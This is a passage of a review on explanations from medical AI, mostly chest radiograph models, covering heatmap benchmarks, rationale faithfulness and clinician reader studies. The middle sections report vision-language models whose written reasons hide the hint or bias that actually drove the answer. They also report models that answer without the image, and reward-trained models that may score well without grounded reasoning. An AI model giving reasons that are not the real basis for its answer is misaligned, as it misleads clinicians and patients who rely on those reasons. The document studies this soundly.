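| Grad-CAM | 34.5% | 8.5% | 20.3% |
| Occlusion | 22.2% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7% | 9.4% | 13.1% |
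| Attention rollout | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.8% |

Gradient-weighted attention, the runner-up on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, covered at least 99.9% of the boxed area on all three datasets. It was probably marking nearly the whole image, so its scores are about what one would get with no explanation. Grad-CAM did worse than that on two of the three datasets. Because the boxed region is known to have mattered in these cases, the result is one of the clearest signs that the usual heatmap methods don't work well on vision-language models.

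MedFocus leads on ImaGenome partly because the 11 regions it chooses from come from that dataset. ImaGenome's boxes also mark anatomical regions, so the correct answer is often one of MedFocus's options. VinDr-CXR has tighter boxes around the disease itself, and on that dataset MedFocus beat plain occlusion by only 1.3 points. MedFocus usually picks one or both lungs, which is little help to a doctor looking for a nodule.

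The test setup also put the earlier methods at some disadvantage. The researchers used the same cutoff to convert every heatmap to boxes. Choosing the cutoff separately for each method and model raised occlusion's average IoU from 20.4% to 25.8%, compared with 37.9% for MedFocus. Occlusion hid patches only 8 pixels wide, and RISE used 64 random masks per image instead of the thousands in its original version. Some of MedFocus's advantage may come from hiding areas large enough to affect the answer.

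The researchers checked that MedFocus wasn't just responding to the black boxes used to hide parts of the image. Hiding the region it selected lowered the average probability of the original answer to 0.22, whereas hiding a box of the same size elsewhere left it at 0.57. But MedFocus selects the region because hiding it has the largest effect, so hiding another box would probably have a smaller effect even if much of the variation in these effects were noise. A fairer control would select the region with one kind of edit and test it with another.

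### Closed models

All three studies tested only models with public weights. Many heatmap methods need the model's attention or gradients, which companies with closed models don't usually provide. Lotfinia and colleagues left out closed models because they wanted word probabilities and fixed settings, but they point out that the swaps need only the model's answers. Anyone who can query a closed model could run the swaps on it.

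*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes simpler tests of some closed models, in which researchers removed the image from medical questions that couldn't properly be answered without it. Most models still gave a diagnosis, often the correct one. In one multiple-choice example, GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro all chose the same rare bowel disease without the image, while GPT-4o declined to answer. The results show that models can score well on a benchmark by guessing or from memory but, as with the cat photograph, they don't show that these models ignore an image when they have one.

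*MC-CXR* (2026) tested newer closed models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on chest radiographs accompanied by misleading context. This measures how easily other information can disrupt an answer, not whether the answer depends on a highlighted region. None of the three companies' services identified the exact version of the model that had answered. This would also be a problem for a swap test, because a hospital that tested one of these models could not be sure that the result still applied a month later.

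## Are a model's written reasons the ones behind its answer?

Swapping or hiding parts of a radiograph can show whether a model's answer depends on the image, but not whether its written reasons are the ones behind the answer. For example, a model could base a pneumothorax diagnosis on a chest drain but write that a pleural line is visible at the top of the right lung. A radiologist who then finds the line will probably think the reasoning is sound.

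### Before, after or beside the answer

A vision-language model writes one word or word piece at a time, and each depends on the image, the question and everything written so far. Reasoning written before the answer can therefore influence the answer, but reasoning written afterward can't, though it may still correctly describe what caused the answer.

A separate language model can also write a rationale for an ordinary classifier, such as a DenseNet-121, after the classifier has produced its score. The language model usually receives the classifier's internal features and predictions, which it turns into a sentence.

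### Learning to write like a radiologist

The usual way to train such a writer is to have it reproduce sentences that radiologists wrote. One dataset, MIMIC-NLE, contains 38,003 pairs of images and explanations, which software extracted from the MIMIC-CXR reports. If $w_1,\dots,w_T$ are the words of the radiologist's explanation for radiograph $x$, training minimizes

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_{<t},x)$$

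The training target, a radiologist's report, doesn't contain the classifier's reasoning. Suppose one classifier detects pneumothorax by the pleural line and another by the chest drain. For the same patient, the models that write explanations for the two classifiers learn from the same sentence about a pleural line, and the second gets a perfect score for a false explanation. Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026) make this argument in *WeNLEX* and add that wrong predictions are the clearest case. A report explains the radiologist's conclusion, so it can't supply the reasons for a classifier's mistake.

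Collecting more reasoning data from radiologists doesn't ensure that a model's written reasons are the ones behind its answer. *CheXthought* contains 103,592 reasoning traces from 501 radiologists, and models trained on them classified findings more accurately. But the traces record how radiologists reached their conclusions, and a model can learn to write similar reasoning without using it to reach its own conclusions.

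Having doctors grade the text doesn't test faithfulness either. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, on 207 image quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model answered 81.6% correctly, compared with 77.8% for physicians working without references. But physicians found flaws in its rationales for 35.5% of its correct answers, most often in the description of the image.

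GPT-4V is now outdated, but that result showed early on that a model can answer correctly and still give wrong reasons. The physicians judged whether the reasons were true, not whether they led to the answer. GPT-4V may have relied on a mistaken description to reach its answer, or written a flawless one that played no part in it. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the same point about the checklists that researchers now use to grade clinical reasoning. Researchers can use them to verify what the model wrote, but they need an experiment to find out whether that text caused the answer.

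### Redrawing the radiograph from its explanation

WeNLEX trains a model to explain the predictions of a separate classifier, here a DenseNet-121, and tries to make the explanations faithful as part of that training. For each diagnosis the classifier predicts, the explanation model produces a vector of 768 numbers, which a decoder can turn into a sentence. Another network generates a small radiograph from the vector, and the classifier processes that image. If the explanation captures what the classifier detected, the classifier's features for the generated image should be similar to those for the original.

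Write $\phi$ for the classifier's features, $G$ for the drawing network and $e_1,\dots,e_K$ for the codes of a patient's $K$ explanations. The penalty is the distance

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}=\Big\lVert\,\phi(x)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi\big(G(e_k)\big)\Big\rVert_2$$

The average is there because the original features reflect all the diagnoses at once. A further penalty applies when a drawing doesn't reproduce the classifier's prediction for its diagnosis, even if that prediction is wrong. To keep the sentences plausible, training also pulls the codes towards those of real explanations, using only five examples per diagnosis.

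Rio-Torto and colleagues compared WeNLEX with their earlier model for writing explanations, which was trained directly on radiologists' explanations. In their deletion test, they used CheXagent to find the area of the radiograph that each explanation described, then hid that area and reran the classifier.

| Measure | Earlier writer | WeNLEX, classifier fixed | WeNLEX, classifier trained with it |
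|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's AUROC | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.673 |
| Predictions that flipped in the deletion test | 97.6% | 91.5% | 95.7% |
| Average change in the classifier's output | 0.565 | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| Match with the evidence the classifier predicted (F1, out of 100) | 10.4 | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| CheXagent recovers the prediction from the text alone | 90.0% | 90.5% | 91.2% |

The earlier writer, which the paper describes as unfaithful in principle, did best on the deletion test, but it was explaining a different classifier, so the scores aren't directly comparable. More than nine in ten predictions flipped for every version, and the comparison has no control that hides a random area of the same size, so the flips may mostly show that the classifier is easy to disturb.

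The fairest test of the feature penalty is to train the writer with and without it while keeping the classifier fixed. Adding the penalty raised the evidence score from 7.6 to 9.3 and the flips from 92.0% to 92.5%, a slight improvement at best. The evidence score is low for every version. It measures whether the text contains the same supporting signs, such as a lung opacity, that the classifier predicted. The high scores in the last row are less impressive than they look, because the writer receives the name of the diagnosis and only has to repeat it.

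Even a perfect feature match wouldn't prove that the text states the cause of the prediction, because the drawing network is trained together with the writing network. If most patients with a pneumothorax have a drain, the drawing network can learn to draw a drain whenever the text describes a pleural line. The features would then match and the classifier would give the same prediction, but the doctor would read about a pleural line when the classifier had relied on the drain.

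The drawing also comes from the code rather than the finished sentence, and the code can contain details that the words leave out, much as a concept score can contain more information than its name conveys. The features come from the second of the DenseNet's four main blocks, where they describe a lot about the image that later layers may not use. Rio-Torto and colleagues tried other layers, and none was clearly better. A good match would mean only that the code describes the image well in the classifier's terms, not that the sentence explains the score.

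### A fluent No to every pneumothorax

Written reasons fail most plainly when a model answers first and explains afterwards. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* asked five open models 6,048 questions about ChestX-ray14 images. Each model had to begin with Yes or No and then explain briefly. Half of the 864 questions about pneumothorax had a positive label.

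Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B answered No to all 864. On the same 432 positive cases, MedGemma detected 38% and Lingshu, another medical model, detected 67%. For one positive radiograph, HuatuoGPT and MedGemma both gave explanations that read like a radiology report. HuatuoGPT wrote that the lungs were well expanded, that there was no air outside them and that the structures in the middle of the chest hadn't shifted. MedGemma cited a visible pleural line.

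HuatuoGPT's written reasons describe this patient's lungs, but it answered No to this question for every patient. A fixed tendency to answer No explains that better than anything in the image does.

Qwen missed every pneumothorax under each of four prompts, and a version ten times larger found only 19 of the 432. On a second dataset, in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, Qwen and HuatuoGPT again missed all 432 positive cases, including the 144 largest. Qwen's average confidence on the ChestX-ray14 pneumothorax questions was 97.6%, but it was right only half the time.

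The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the numbers inside each model just before it answered. On the outlined dataset, the probe detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.716 for Qwen and 0.746 for HuatuoGPT. They conclude that the models represent the finding internally but suppress it at the output. That conclusion may be too strong, because on ChestX-ray14 the figures were only 0.545 and 0.613, and both fell below 0.5 when the positives were limited to 92 patients without a visible drain. The outlines confirm a pneumothorax but don't rule out a drain, so the probe could be detecting drains. As the paper acknowledges, a probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

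### A hint that never appears in the reasons

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer may influence that answer. One way to test this reasoning is to add something to the input that influences the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

Suppose a model correctly answers that a radiograph shows no pneumothorax. A tester keeps the same image and adds one sentence to the question: "A radiologist thinks there is a pneumothorax." The model now answers Yes and writes that a thin pleural line is visible at the top of the right lung. The hint was the only change, so it produced the new answer, but the model gives the pleural line as its reason. A doctor who saw only the second response could not tell that the hint had changed the answer.

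Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, counted how often this happens, using pictures of coloured shapes instead of radiographs. They took 50 pictures that Qwen2.5-VL-7B described correctly and added marks that endorsed a wrong answer. The model chose the wrong answer for 44 of them, and in 40 of those cases its reasoning never mentioned the marks. If $F$ is the share of answers that follow the hint and $a$ is the share of those that acknowledge it, the rate of silent failures is

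$$F(1-a)=\frac{44}{50}\Big(1-\frac{4}{44}\Big)=0.80$$

They then added a written hint for the same wrong answer. The model gave wrong answers on 49 pictures, but its reasoning omitted both hints in only 6 of those cases, so the silent rate fell to 0.12. Measuring only disclosure would have shown a big improvement even though the model was making more mistakes. The disclosure was also partial. The reasoning mentioned only the written hint in 35 of the 49 cases and mentioned the marks in just 8.

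Asking for honesty didn't help much either. On 40 matched pictures, a prompt that asked the model to set out its evidence and acknowledge any hints cut silent failures from 6 to 0, but the model still followed the hints on 39 of them. These results are for one model on artificial pictures, and the other three models varied, but they show that a model can name a bad hint in its rationale and still follow it.

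### The same test on chest radiographs

*Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* (Moll, Graf and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to questions about chest radiographs, testing six vision-language models with controlled changes to the text and the image. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) lists these changes as a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer and a box drawn on the image.

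An evaluator scored the models' reasoning on three axes: clinical fidelity (whether the reasoning is medically sound), causal attribution (whether it credits what influenced the answer), and confidence calibration (whether its tone of certainty is justified). To check the evaluator, four radiologists also scored a sample. The table gives the rank correlation between the evaluator's scores and the radiologists' (Kendall's tau-b), followed by the models' scores.

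| Axis | Agreement with radiologists | Proprietary models | Open-source models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 0.670 | 25.0% | 1.4% |
| Clinical fidelity | 0.387 | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| Confidence calibration | 0.091 | – | – |

On every axis, the evaluator agreed with the radiologists about as well as they agreed with one another. For confidence, this is weak support for the evaluator, because some of the radiologists barely agreed with one another either. Moll and colleagues rightly advise caution with that axis.

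The attribution scores are the most useful result because they bear on faithfulness and are the best validated. The proprietary models scored far higher on attribution than the open-source ones, but their 25% is still low. The two groups scored about the same on clinical fidelity, which is closer to plausibility. Some of the open-source models matched the proprietary ones on accuracy, so a hospital comparing accuracy alone would have missed the difference in attribution.

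Text cues changed the explanations more than visual cues did. Moll and colleagues also found that acknowledging a cue didn't ensure grounded reasoning, which fits the results with coloured shapes.

### Editing the reasoning

Tests with hints check whether a model's reasoning leaves out something that affected its answer. Bhowal and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on what the reasoning contains. They changed one clinical detail in a model's own text and had the model continue from there. For example, if "the heart appears enlarged" becomes "the heart appears normal", the answer to "Is the heart enlarged?" should change from Yes to No. They counted only edits that implied a different answer. Their questions came from VQA-RAD, which mixes chest radiographs with head and abdominal scans.

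LLaVA-Med gave the answer that the edited text implied in 73.5% of cases, and MedGemma in 61.6%. Rewording the text without changing its clinical content altered only 3.3% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 0.5% of MedGemma's, so the models were responding to the content. Both models followed the same edited text less often when the prompt presented it as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med in 33.3% of cases and MedGemma in 55.9%.

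Bhowal and colleagues conclude that both models use their stated reasoning in most of these cases. That seems fair, but the reasoning was short, averaging 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma, and the most common edit changed whether a finding was present, which nearly states the answer. Changing the side of the body was a harder test. LLaVA-Med followed 17.2% of those edits and MedGemma 47.4%, though these figures come from only 29 and 38 questions. A doctor therefore can't assume that a model based its answer on the side named in its reasoning.

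The test also doesn't show where the model's written reasoning came from. In the image-swap study, a converted version of LLaVA-Med gave the same answers whichever patient's radiograph it received. A model like that could base its reasoning on the wording of the question and then answer from that reasoning, so neither would depend on the patient's radiograph.

Deleting reasoning steps is simpler than editing them. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* describes a test by Afolabi and colleagues that uses medical questions, removes one reasoning step at a time, and counts a step as causal only if the answer changes. If two steps are each enough to produce the answer, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so the test misses both. Hiding one patch of an image at a time has the same limitation.

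### Models trained to reason

Some newer models learn to reason by reinforcement learning, in which training rewards good outputs instead of supplying the right words. The model in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) first imitates radiologist-style reasoning. It then trains with a method called GRPO, using rewards that come from abnormality labels. The model writes several responses to the same radiograph, each response $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, and training makes it more or less likely according to

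$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Suppose two correct responses each get a reward of 1 and two incorrect ones get 0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which are both 0.5, gives the correct responses +1 and the incorrect ones −1. If both correct responses cite a pleural line, but the model used that line for only one of them and relied on a drain for the other, training still encourages both equally. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes the general argument for language models.

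There is little direct evidence for chest radiographs. One of the five models in the pneumothorax study, MedVLM-R1, was trained by reinforcement learning for medical reasoning. It answered No to 98.6% of all questions and produced no reasoning, even when the prompt allowed it, so there were no written reasons to test.

Studies of other medical images give some reason for concern about training that rewards correct answers. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), it raised accuracy but made the models rely less on the image. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026), neither of two models trained this way was significantly more accurate than the model it started from, and one scored best when it received no image. On general images, *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that this training can raise accuracy while making the written reasoning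 less reliable.

*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) found that models often answered medical image questions less accurately when they reasoned first than when they answered directly. This is mild evidence that the reasoning has some effect on the answer, since text that had no effect shouldn't lower accuracy.

Another option is to reward the reasoning as well as the result. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks the final report as well as the coordinates and finding that a model gives for each region. Rewarding both the reasoning and the report worked better than rewarding either alone. When training didn't check coordinates and findings together, the model tended to repeat the same finding for different regions.

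This makes the reasoning more likely to be true, which helps anyone who checks it against the film. But a model could still earn full reward for accurate notes on every region and then write its report without using them. Researchers could test this by changing one region's finding in the notes and checking whether the report changes too.

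## Do explanations make clinicians more accurate?

An explanation may help clinicians whether or not it is faithful, so researchers test its usefulness separately, in reader studies that compare clinicians' accuracy with and without it.

### Help or persuasion?

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. A good explanation would reduce both. An explanation that is merely persuasive makes the doctor agree more often whether the advice is right or wrong, so it reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance.

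To tell these apart, a study needs to show doctors both correct and wrong advice, each with and without an explanation. A group that works without AI is also useful, but it can't replace the group that gets unexplained advice, because if doctors with explained advice do better than doctors with no AI, the difference may come from the advice alone.

Suppose the task is a yes-or-no question and the AI is right in a share $q$ of cases. An explanation raises agreement with correct advice by $a$ and agreement with wrong advice by $b$. Accuracy then changes by

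$$qa-(1-q)b$$

If the explanation only persuades, $a$ and $b$ are equal, say 10 percentage points. If the AI is right 80% of the time, doctors' accuracy then rises by 8 − 2 = 6 points, even though the explanation didn't help them tell good advice from bad. If the AI is right half the time, their accuracy doesn't change, and if it is right 30% of the time, their accuracy falls by 4 points. So the result of such a study depends partly on how accurate the researchers make the AI.

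### Arrows on advice that was always right

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, recruited 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest radiographs but have little formal training in doing so. Each participant reviewed eight radiographs, each with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. Half of them also had arrows pointing to the area the diagnosis was based on. Participants either agreed with the diagnosis or gave another one.

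The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042). The 3.4-point rise among the radiologists was not significant (p = 0.12). The radiologists had little room to improve on most cases, but the arrows seemed to help them more on the hardest one. The analysis covers only six cases, because one radiograph was normal and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

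All the advice was correct, so participants were accurate exactly when they agreed with it, and the study can't show whether the arrows helped them read the X-rays or only persuaded them to accept the advice. The researchers also told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Accuracy was higher with the AI label than with the radiologist label, by 4.2 points among non-radiologists and 3.2 among radiologists. Neither difference was significant by itself, but both were nearly as large as the effects of the arrows, even though the label contained no evidence about the patient.

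Gaube and colleagues used only correct advice because they wanted to test an ideal case. They expect their participants would also have followed wrong advice, since physicians often did in an earlier experiment with the same materials.

### Boxes or example images

In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest radiographs and then saw advice from a simulated AI tool called ChestAId. Most of the physicians were still in training. The advice was right on six radiographs and wrong on two, and the physicians could accept, edit or reject it.

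One group saw a box around the abnormality. The other saw a typical radiograph of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar. The physicians' accuracy was:

| Advice | Box on the image | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was right, physicians were clearly more accurate with boxes than with example images. When it was wrong, they were slightly less accurate with boxes. That difference was not significant, but two wrong cases per physician may have been too few to detect a real one. Averaged over the six correct and two wrong cases, accuracy was 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with example images.

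Part of the advantage may have come from physicians checking the advice less. Those who saw boxes agreed with it more readily and after less thought, whether or not it was right. The researchers call this reliance without verification "simple trust". The physicians didn't rate boxes as significantly more useful than example images, so they may not have noticed the effect.

Nobody in this experiment saw advice without an explanation, so it's unclear whether the boxes helped or the example images made physicians doubt correct advice. It's also hard to say how much the wrong advice reduced accuracy, because the experiment didn't measure how well physicians did on those cases without it.

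The tool also displayed a confidence level. Non-radiologists were more accurate with boxes than with example images only when confidence was high, and radiologists only when it was low. The boxes were also more precise at high confidence, so either the displayed confidence level or the precision of the boxes could explain the difference.

### Heatmaps from a biased model

Radiologists made the explanations in both of those experiments. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested heatmaps and included some deliberately biased models. The participants were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital inpatients in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure that included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest radiograph. For each patient, they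 judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI, and average accuracy was 73.0%. They then assessed six patients with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The table shows the change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

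| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heatmaps raised accuracy by 1.5 points with the standard model, but the two intervals overlap heavily. With the biased model, heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, which was not significant (interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a 7.2-point recovery would leave more than a third of the loss.

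The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps visibly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians could have noticed the bias from these features, which the heatmaps in the three-site study didn't allow, but the explanations still didn't help much.

One reason may be that the clinicians weren't looking for bias. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of participants didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased. Explanations also didn't help people in the dog-breed experiment who hadn't been warned about shortcuts. The researchers suggested that clinicians may need more training with heatmaps, or that text explanations might work better.

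### Text was more persuasive than heatmaps

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) found that written explanations led to more over-reliance on the AI than heatmaps did. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest radiographs but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 radiographs, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's suggestion alone, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a written explanation, and with both. The AI suggested one finding per image and was right 70% of the time. Participants rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present.

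These explanations came from a real model, unlike the arrows and boxes. The model joined a DenseNet to a text generator trained on radiologists' explanations. The classifier was always the same, although participants thought they were using four different AI models.

Three radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct clinical information it contained. These ratings don't measure faithfulness. Kayser and colleagues call an explanation "insightful" if it is relatively correct when the advice is right, or relatively incorrect when the advice is wrong. Otherwise, they call it "deceptive".

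Across all cases, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heatmap alone. The worst combination was wrong advice with a relatively correct text, where participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. In one such case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs but gave an explanation that the radiologists rated highly.

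Text did reduce under-reliance. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heatmaps. Both results fit the idea that text persuades people to agree with the AI, since participants agreed with it 67.3% of the time with text and 63.8% on average in the other conditions. If agreement rose by those 3.5 points for both right and wrong advice, the formula gives an accuracy gain of only 1.4 points, which could easily be missed in the overall average.

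The most encouraging result was that insightful explanations combining text and a heatmap raised accuracy compared with no explanation. (The paper gives the gain as 4.3 points in one place and 6.3 in another.) But deceptive heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, and a doctor can't know in advance which kind she has. The team chose cases to spread explanation quality evenly, so the study doesn't show how often a real tool would produce each kind. After correction for multiple tests, some differences were no longer significant, but the benefit of insightful combined explanations remained.

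### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a randomized experiment with 101 US radiologists who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, typing the diagnosis in their own words. Every case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, but none of the images was a chest radiograph.

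GPT-4, now an older model, supplied the advice in three formats, and a fourth group had no AI:

| Advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change from no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – | – |
| Single diagnosis | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 30 | 65% for the top one | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points |

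The gain of 12.2 points includes the benefit of the advice itself. Step-by-step reasoning added 7.2 points compared with a single diagnosis, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2. Even this smaller gain isn't purely the effect of the explanation, because GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step.

Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the results still favored step-by-step reasoning. But when they kept only the cases where all three formats were equally correct, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with a single diagnosis, and they found no significant effect. This second comparison is the cleanest test of the explanation alone, but it is inconclusive, and they point out that it leaves out cases where the AI's help made a larger difference.

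They conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. That is true compared with the ranked list. When the list's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. But radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) as with a single diagnosis (25.0% to 30.6%). They followed correct advice more often with step-by-step reasoning (91% to 94% of cases) than with a single diagnosis (81% to 90%).

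This result is better than pure persuasion, which would also have raised agreement with wrong advice. But GPT-4 was wrong on only four cases in the step-by-step condition, so the 30.4% is a rough estimate. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists, so radiologists could have improved just by agreeing with it more often.

The finding that format matters probably applies to chest radiographs better than the size of the gain does. Some of the cases involved uncommon diseases, such as a parasitic infection of the liver, where written reasoning could remind a radiologist of something she hadn't considered. A rationale for a chest X-ray finding usually names a sign she already knows, such as a blunted corner for effusion. She needs to decide whether the sign is there, and reading that it is may not help. Only eight of the participants listed heart and chest imaging among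 their specialties.

### What physicians liked

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, published in May, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) compared more explanation formats in a survey of 33 people, of whom 15% were medical students and 12% worked in radiology. The survey covered heatmaps, boxes, written reports and chatbot conversations about chest radiographs, as well as four combinations of an image and text, and a diagnosis with no explanation.

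Participants rated each format from 1 to 5 on four qualities. These are the averages for three of the nine options:

| Quality | Box and report | Heatmap | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 4.18 | 2.73 | 3.24 |
| Complete | 3.91 | 2.03 | 1.85 |
| Speeds up diagnosis | 3.82 | 2.06 | 2.64 |
| Usable in practice | 3.88 | 2.42 | 2.64 |

Participants preferred a box with a report on all four qualities, while heatmaps scored below no explanation on three. The survey gives much weaker evidence about accuracy, because participants saw only one correct and one wrong diagnosis in each format, so differences between formats may come from the particular radiographs. Participants trusted about half of the wrong diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses, but even with a box and report, 32% of participants' diagnoses were false and 20% were partly false.

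The explanations also varied in how easily they exposed an error. In one example, the AI diagnosed atelectasis, but the report beside it described a small pneumothorax and didn't mention atelectasis. A careful reader could see that something was wrong without looking at the image, whereas a single heatmap rarely conflicts so clearly with its label.

Clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to which explanations make them more accurate. Participants in *Fool Me Once?* liked text best and heatmaps least, although text did the most to make them accept wrong advice. They also judged the model with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the model with text, though the two were equally accurate. Clinicians do not always dislike heatmaps. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM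 highly for understandability and trust. Such ratings, like radiologists' grades for heatmaps, mostly measure plausibility.

### Why the results differ

The studies gave different readers different explanations, and their AI advice was right at very different rates:

| Experiment | Readers | Advice correct | Who or what made the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | Radiologists and other physicians | 100% | A radiologist |
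| ChestAId | Radiologists and other physicians | 75% | Radiologists |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists | 65% to 80% | GPT-4 |
| Kayser and colleagues | Doctors and students, not radiologists | 70% | A chest X-ray model |
| Wagner and Schlippe | Mostly physicians outside radiology | 50% | Several tools, partly simulated |

(The study of the biased model doesn't fit into one row, since half of its AI-assisted cases used a standard model and half a biased one.)

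Non-specialists seem to gain more than specialists from being shown where to look. An arrow can show an emergency doctor a patch that she would have missed but a radiologist would usually have seen. The systematic review includes a similar result from brain MRI. The accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap, but the second increase was not significant. But less experienced readers are also less able to check an explanation, which may be why text misled the participants in *Fool Me Once?* so easily.

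The benefit of an explanation also depends on whether the reader can detect the AI's error from it, and whether she tries. Poor heatmaps helped participants reject wrong advice in *Fool Me Once?*, but heatmaps that highlighted bone density did little to help clinicians using the biased models. Kayser and colleagues asked participants after every case how useful the explanation had been in deciding whether the AI was right, partly to make them engage with it. They also doubled the pay of the top 20%. A doctor on a busy ward has neither the question nor the financial incentive, so heatmaps may help her less than they helped those participants.

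Experiments that use explanations made by radiologists probably give the most favorable picture of how explanations affect accuracy. An arrow that a radiologist placed to support a correct diagnosis points to a real sign of disease, whereas a model can produce a poor explanation for a correct prediction or a convincing one for a mistake. In the ChestAId experiment, radiologists designed the explanations to look realistic even when the advice was wrong.

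These experiments also show that an explanation can raise accuracy without being faithful. No model produced the arrows, so they couldn't reflect a model's computation, but they still helped the non-radiologists. Spitzer and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-4's stated reasoning produced its diagnoses, and they acknowledge that explanations from such models can be unfaithful. A hospital could therefore benefit from a persuasive rationale, even if it is unfaithful, as long as the advice is usually right.

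The same explanation could make doctors less accurate if the AI's advice gets worse. In the three-site study, only 34% to 53% of the flags were correct. Suppose an explanation made doctors agree with an extra 10% of both the correct and the incorrect flags. Their accuracy on flagged findings would change by between −3.2 and +0.6 percentage points. An experiment in which the AI was right 80% of the time would have shown a gain of 6 points from the same explanation.

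### Testing explanations in routine care

In all of these experiments, the participants read test cases outside routine care, often online, and their answers didn't affect anyone's treatment. Gaube and colleagues note that this may have changed how much the participants relied on the advice.

A trial in routine care could give all clinicians the same AI predictions, show explanations to a random subset, and compare the two groups' diagnoses and their patients' treatment. Comparing explained AI with no AI would be less informative, because it couldn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

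It isn't clear whether anyone has run such a trial for chest radiographs. Spitzer and colleagues leave field experiments to future research. The systematic review rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it assessed, at low risk of bias. These include prospective deployments, but a deployment can measure the effect of explanations only if some clinicians see the predictions without them.

Such a trial would also need to last for months, because over thousands of radiographs doctors might learn which explanations to distrust, or might stop reading the explanations. In *Fool Me Once?*, participants spent an average of 36.0 seconds on a radiograph without an explanation and 43.1 seconds when they had both text and a heatmap.
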